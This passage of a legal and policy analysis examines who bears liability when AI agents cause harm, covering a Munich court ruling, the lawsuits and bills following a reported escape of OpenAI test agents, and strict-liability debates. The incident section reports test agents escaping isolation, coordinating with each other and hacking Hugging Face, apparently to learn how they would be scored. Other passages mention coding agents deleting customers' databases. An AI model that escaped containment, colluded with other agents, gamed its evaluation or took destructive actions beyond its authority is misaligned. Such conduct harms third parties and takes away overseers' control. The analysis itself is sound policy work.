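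### "Users can check"

A vendor facing a claim is likely to argue that the user could have checked the command. A regional court in Munich rejected a similar argument in May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for a certain publisher together with the German word for "scam", the summary answered "yes" and described subscription traps. It also connected the publisher with dubious companies, although none of the linked pages did.

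Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they should not blindly trust AI-generated information. The court held that whoever makes a statement is not normally released from liability just because readers could disprove it with further research. The summary made sense by itself and carried no warning, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

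That last point applies strongly to auto mode, because a vendor that sells a feature that spares customers from checking is in a poor position to blame them for not checking.

The rest of the analogy is weaker. Under a rule that requires no fault, the court ordered Google to stop making the statements, but it did not award damages. The publisher took no part in the exchange between Google and its users, so the ruling helps the patient more than the booking company, which chose the agent and could read the vendor's warnings. The judges also relied on Google's sole control over its AI and algorithms, whereas a coding agent's customer controls which tokens and folders the agent can use.

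German courts have also not settled the issue. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin ruling, issued four days after the Munich one, that treated AI summaries as information drawn from other people's websites and did not attribute them to the search company. The Berlin case involved trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't directly contradict each other. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm moving in the same direction as Munich, and notes that the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

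### Who probably pays

The table assumes that the vendor uses standard terms and that, in the EU, the new directive covers the agent. Insurance could move any of these losses to somebody else.

| Who suffers the loss | United States | European Union | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking company (lost database) | The company itself, apart from a small capped sum | Mostly the company itself; the directive gives it no claim | High in both |
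| Hobbyist (deleted photographs) | The hobbyist | The vendor if the agent was defective, less any reduction for the hobbyist's own fault | High in the US; untested in the EU |
| Clinics (lost income) | The booking company, up to the cap in its contract; the clinics bear the rest | The same, under national contract law | Fairly high, but it depends on the contract |
| Patient who becomes ill | The booking company, and possibly the vendor | The vendor if the agent was defective; the booking company if its software was defective or it was careless | Moderate for the booking company; low for the vendor |
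| Patient who suffers only distress | Usually nobody | Possibly the clinic or the booking company, under data protection law | Fairly high in the US; low in the EU |

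## Lawsuits and proposed laws since the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. The breach has led to two lawsuits in California and several bills in Congress, any of which could change who pays when an agent harms a third party.

OpenAI disclosed the breach that month and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Nobody at the company had asked them to attack anyone.

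OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so the breach is more relevant to vendors' duties than to customers'. It is weak evidence of how Codex behaves on a developer's laptop, because OpenAI was testing experimental models. But it clearly raises the question of whether a company is responsible for harm that its agents caused and no human intended.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Plaintiffs can use that law to enforce other statutes, in this case California's computer crime statute. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems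 without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The allegation about the agents' knowledge is unusual. A program is not a legal person, so its knowledge would matter only if the court attributed it to OpenAI, as it might an employee's knowledge. Attributing it this way would be close to Schneier's view that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. The allegation about employees is more conventional. Willful blindness usually means that someone believed a fact was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. LASST points to decisions people made, such as disabling the agents' cyber safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

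LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the attack, though it was not a victim. It wants an injunction, not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

California then sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, which covers conditions that threaten a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it should have known was flawed. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and discovered the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Finally, it accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public about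 its safeguards.

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those cases came before July, they would be strong evidence, because OpenAI would have had good reason to expect another. Later cases can't show what the company should have foreseen in July, but they support the state's request for an injunction.

The attorney general also argues that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The argument is persuasive as far as cost goes, because securing one company's test environment is much cheaper than securing every computer its agents could reach. But outsiders would have to pay for some of this protection anyway, because they also need it against criminals. LASST makes a similar complaint about a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations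 to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

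The first part of the reply answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of carelessness, since repairs after an accident don't show that a company was careful beforehand. The second part could help either side. If every lab has the problem, perhaps nobody knows how to solve it, but OpenAI also had reason to expect it. A common practice can also be unreasonable. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs carried them.

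The state wants an injunction, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if 80 losses of control counted once each, and $2.5 billion if a million misled users did. An injunction could matter more than either penalty because it could require precautions before the next test.

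### Hacking that nobody intended

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why the law may not cover the breach. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, which includes being aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly face charges, and so could a criminal who sent the agents to do it. But OpenAI can argue that none of its people chose Hugging Face as a target or knew about the attack while it was happening.

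Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a criminal indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it adds a person who knew about the conduct, which prosecutors lack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not look to the current CFAA.

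Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose agents hacked someone could plead ignorance, but that nobody can after a second, third or fourth incident. But knowing that an agent might attack somebody is different from knowing that it is attacking Hugging Face. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, and the law doesn't treat each death as a deliberate act. Kajunju's argument is much stronger for negligence or recklessness, which depend on known risks, than for a crime that requires knowledge of the access itself.

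Ohm sees more promise in civil law. He told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both hold AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Even a broader hacking law would not cover many accidents with coding agents. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used the customer's valid token to delete the customer's own data. Hacking laws mainly cover break-ins to other people's systems, so a company whose agent destroys the company's own database needs a remedy under its contract or product liability law.

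### Liability in place of new rules

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Eastland expects this to lead to disputes over who pays.

One reason to prefer liability is that it lets the vendor choose safeguards, since the vendor knows its product best and can change them faster than a regulator can. If Congress had required permission prompts in 2025, the rule would have kept in place prompts that most users approve without much thought. Ohm, who also favours new legislation, praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations.

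Liability does little to deter vendors if injured people can't win in court. American customers already bear nearly all of their own losses, and courts have not settled what a vendor owes to strangers. Relying on lawsuits therefore requires judges to recognise a duty or a statute to create one. Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they protect poorly against accidents whose damages no company could pay.

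The administration has also sought voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump met AI executives, who signed a commitment to "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody can sue over a purely moral duty, but a company that publicly promises controls and doesn't have them could face a deception claim like California's.

### The bills in Congress

Four proposals would change who is liable. In them, "developer" means the vendor, and "deployer" or "operator" means the enterprise or person that uses the agent.

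| Proposal | Whom it would burden, and for what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Vendors, for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises or a defective product; deployers mainly for substantial changes or deliberate misuse | In the Senate since September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators who are reckless about hacking; vendors without reasonable safeguards against it | Announced in the Senate on 1 October 2026 |
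| CLAIM Act | Vendors, by making it easier for third parties to sue them | Draft released on 7 October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Vendors, for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft as of early December 2026 |

None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

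#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* ten months before the breach. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin stressed protecting children online. But the bill's definition of an AI system covers machine-learning software that takes actions towards a set goal, so it would include coding agents.

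An injured person could win by proving that the vendor designed the product carelessly, gave inadequate warnings, or broke an express promise about it. They could also win by proving that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Only this last claim carries strict liability, which means the vendor pays even if it took all possible care. Unless the design was manifestly unreasonable, a claimant who alleges careless design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk.

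Several of the bill's provisions would help the patient in the clinic case. The bill treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so the vendor could not easily argue that it never designed the agent to search for a token. The patient also wouldn't need a contract with the vendor. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, unless other causes were solely responsible. The booking company's token was only one of the causes, so it wouldn't by itself rule out that inference.

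Whether the clinics could sue is less clear. The bill counts financial injury as harm, which would avoid the economic loss rule that normally blocks such claims, and its definition of claimants includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, so a court would have to decide whether a business can sue on its own behalf.

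The new act would bar vendors from "unreasonably" limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. A $12,000 cap on a $500,000 loss would be an obvious one to challenge. The ban would also cover liability under state law, so it might help the booking company even if the company cannot sue under the act.

The bill limits deployers' liability to cases where they substantially modify the product, deliberately misuse it, or have to stand in for a vendor that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. The booking company did neither of the first two when it left a token in a file. If the vendor were in the case and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the booking company on request. The patient could still sue the company for negligence under state law, but the federal claim would not cover the credentials, which were a point of failure in the Replit, Kiro and PocketOS incidents.

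Liability for harm done in bypass mode would be disputed under the bill. Choosing a setting that the vendor supplies is hardly a modification, and using it as the vendor intended is not misuse. A vendor could protect itself by stating that bypass mode is only for isolated machines, which would make deliberate use near production contrary to its intended purpose. The bill could encourage vendors to write narrow statements of intended use instead of making their defaults safer. The rule on careless design would limit this tactic, because a vendor that foresees the misuse may still need a safer design.

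#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy wrote this bill in response to the recent hacks. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would amend the CFAA to make operators and vendors criminally and civilly liable. According to the fullest account, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. A vendor would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

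These standards are stricter for vendors than for users. Any capable coding agent can do some hacking, so a vendor could rarely claim that it didn't know. Most cases would depend on whether the vendor's safeguards were reasonable, which comes close to a legal duty to contain the agent. The rule is severe because "should have known" is a negligence standard, and criminal law usually requires more than negligence.

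Two days before the announcement, Hawley had described a bill that would make AI companies liable for "reckless design", according to Roll Call. A vendor that overlooks an obvious safeguard is careless, but it is reckless only if it knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI might be liable under either standard. A small harness maker that never thought about network access might be liable only under the carelessness standard that 葉 describes.

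The bill would probably do nothing for the clinics, because their database was not lost through hacking in the usual sense.

#### The remaining proposals

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue vendors, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the proposal as a draft that would help people claim damages for harm caused by AI.

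The draft SAFE AI Act would make vendors liable for unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The liability provision addresses the gap in the CFAA because a victim would not have to find a human who meant the harm. The draft has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

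Some bills try to prevent harm without waiting for lawsuits. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for companies to follow (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. That power might have helped during the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days, but an order would come too late to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

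### The debate over strict liability

Ohm urged the senators to make AI developers strictly liable. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, whereas strict liability under the AI LEAD Act still requires a defect. If no better agent exists, an agent that makes one disastrous mistake in a million commands may not be defective, but under the model law its maker would still have to pay if the mistake caused a catastrophe.

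The economic argument for strict liability is that negligence law doesn't make companies pay for harm they cause despite taking reasonable care. In an invented example, a mode that lets agents work unattended all night is worth $8 a year per user to the vendor and its customers, but causes an expected $12 of harm to strangers even with every reasonable safeguard. A careful vendor owes nothing under negligence, so it sells the mode. Strict liability would make it pay an expected $12, so it would have to withdraw the mode or find a better safeguard. If the expected harm were $3, it could pay that and keep selling.

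Strict liability also makes claims easier to prove. A patient knows that the clinic lost an appointment but not what information the agent's checking model received or which safeguards the vendor rejected. Under negligence, the patient's lawyers have to find this out and persuade a jury that the vendor should have acted differently. Under strict liability they do not have to prove that, so cases are cheaper to bring, although lawyers can still argue about what caused the harm.

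#### Open-source work

The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer includes anyone who codes an AI system for others to use, with no exception for volunteers. Volunteers who give their software away earn nothing from it to cover damages or insurance, so many would probably stop publishing if a law made them strictly liable. If a volunteer couldn't pay damages, the company using the software could have to pay instead. A cautious company would then avoid Aider and buy from a rich vendor, even if it could contain Aider on its own.

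The simplest reply is to exempt non-commercial work, as the European Union does. The Future of Life Institute's model law instead applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Neither fully solves the problem, because some companies release powerful open-weight models commercially and cannot control what others do with them. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban such models, which the companies say strengthen defences and transparency. Liability is milder than a ban, but it could have a similar effect on a company that can't monitor or recall its model. If someone else has removed the model's safeguards, it would be fairer to hold the company that runs the agent liable.

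#### Control over customers

A vendor that has to pay for any harm its agents cause will want more control over how customers use them. It might demand access to a customer's cloud accounts or refuse to serve companies that handle medical data. It might also stop selling agents to booking companies and offer clinics its own booking system. That could be safer, because the vendor would control the credentials and backups, but clinics would have fewer suppliers and booking companies could lose their business.

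Vendors have less drastic options, such as raising prices for risky uses or offering discounts to customers with narrow credentials, as insurers do. But the model law would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill. This would stop a powerful vendor from passing the whole cost to its customers. A better law would ban these blanket contracts but let a vendor recover part of the cost from a customer whose carelessness contributed to the harm.

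That right of recovery also gives customers a reason to keep taking care. In the earlier worked example, the cheapest arrangement was for the enterprise to spend $8 on credential controls. If the vendor pays for every accident, the enterprise saves nothing by spending the $8, so it leaves the vendor to supply a sandbox and cover the remaining $10 of losses. If a careless enterprise has to repay that $10, spending the $8 is cheaper.

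#### Innovation and foreign rivals

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China, though they were discussing AI policy in general. The concern has some merit, because legal costs fall on careful companies too, and juries may blame a vendor for accidents its customer caused. A useful product could also disappear if its vendor must pay for all the harm it does but collects only part of its benefit.

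The AI LEAD Act does address one part of the problem, the risk that foreign vendors might escape liability and undercut American ones. A foreign vendor would have to appoint a representative in the United States to receive lawsuits. If the vendor still couldn't be made to pay, its American customer could be liable in its place. Companies would then have a reason to ask whether the supplier of a cheap foreign agent could pay for the agent's mistakes. The rule would do less to protect American vendors in other countries, where their rivals' customers would not face this liability.
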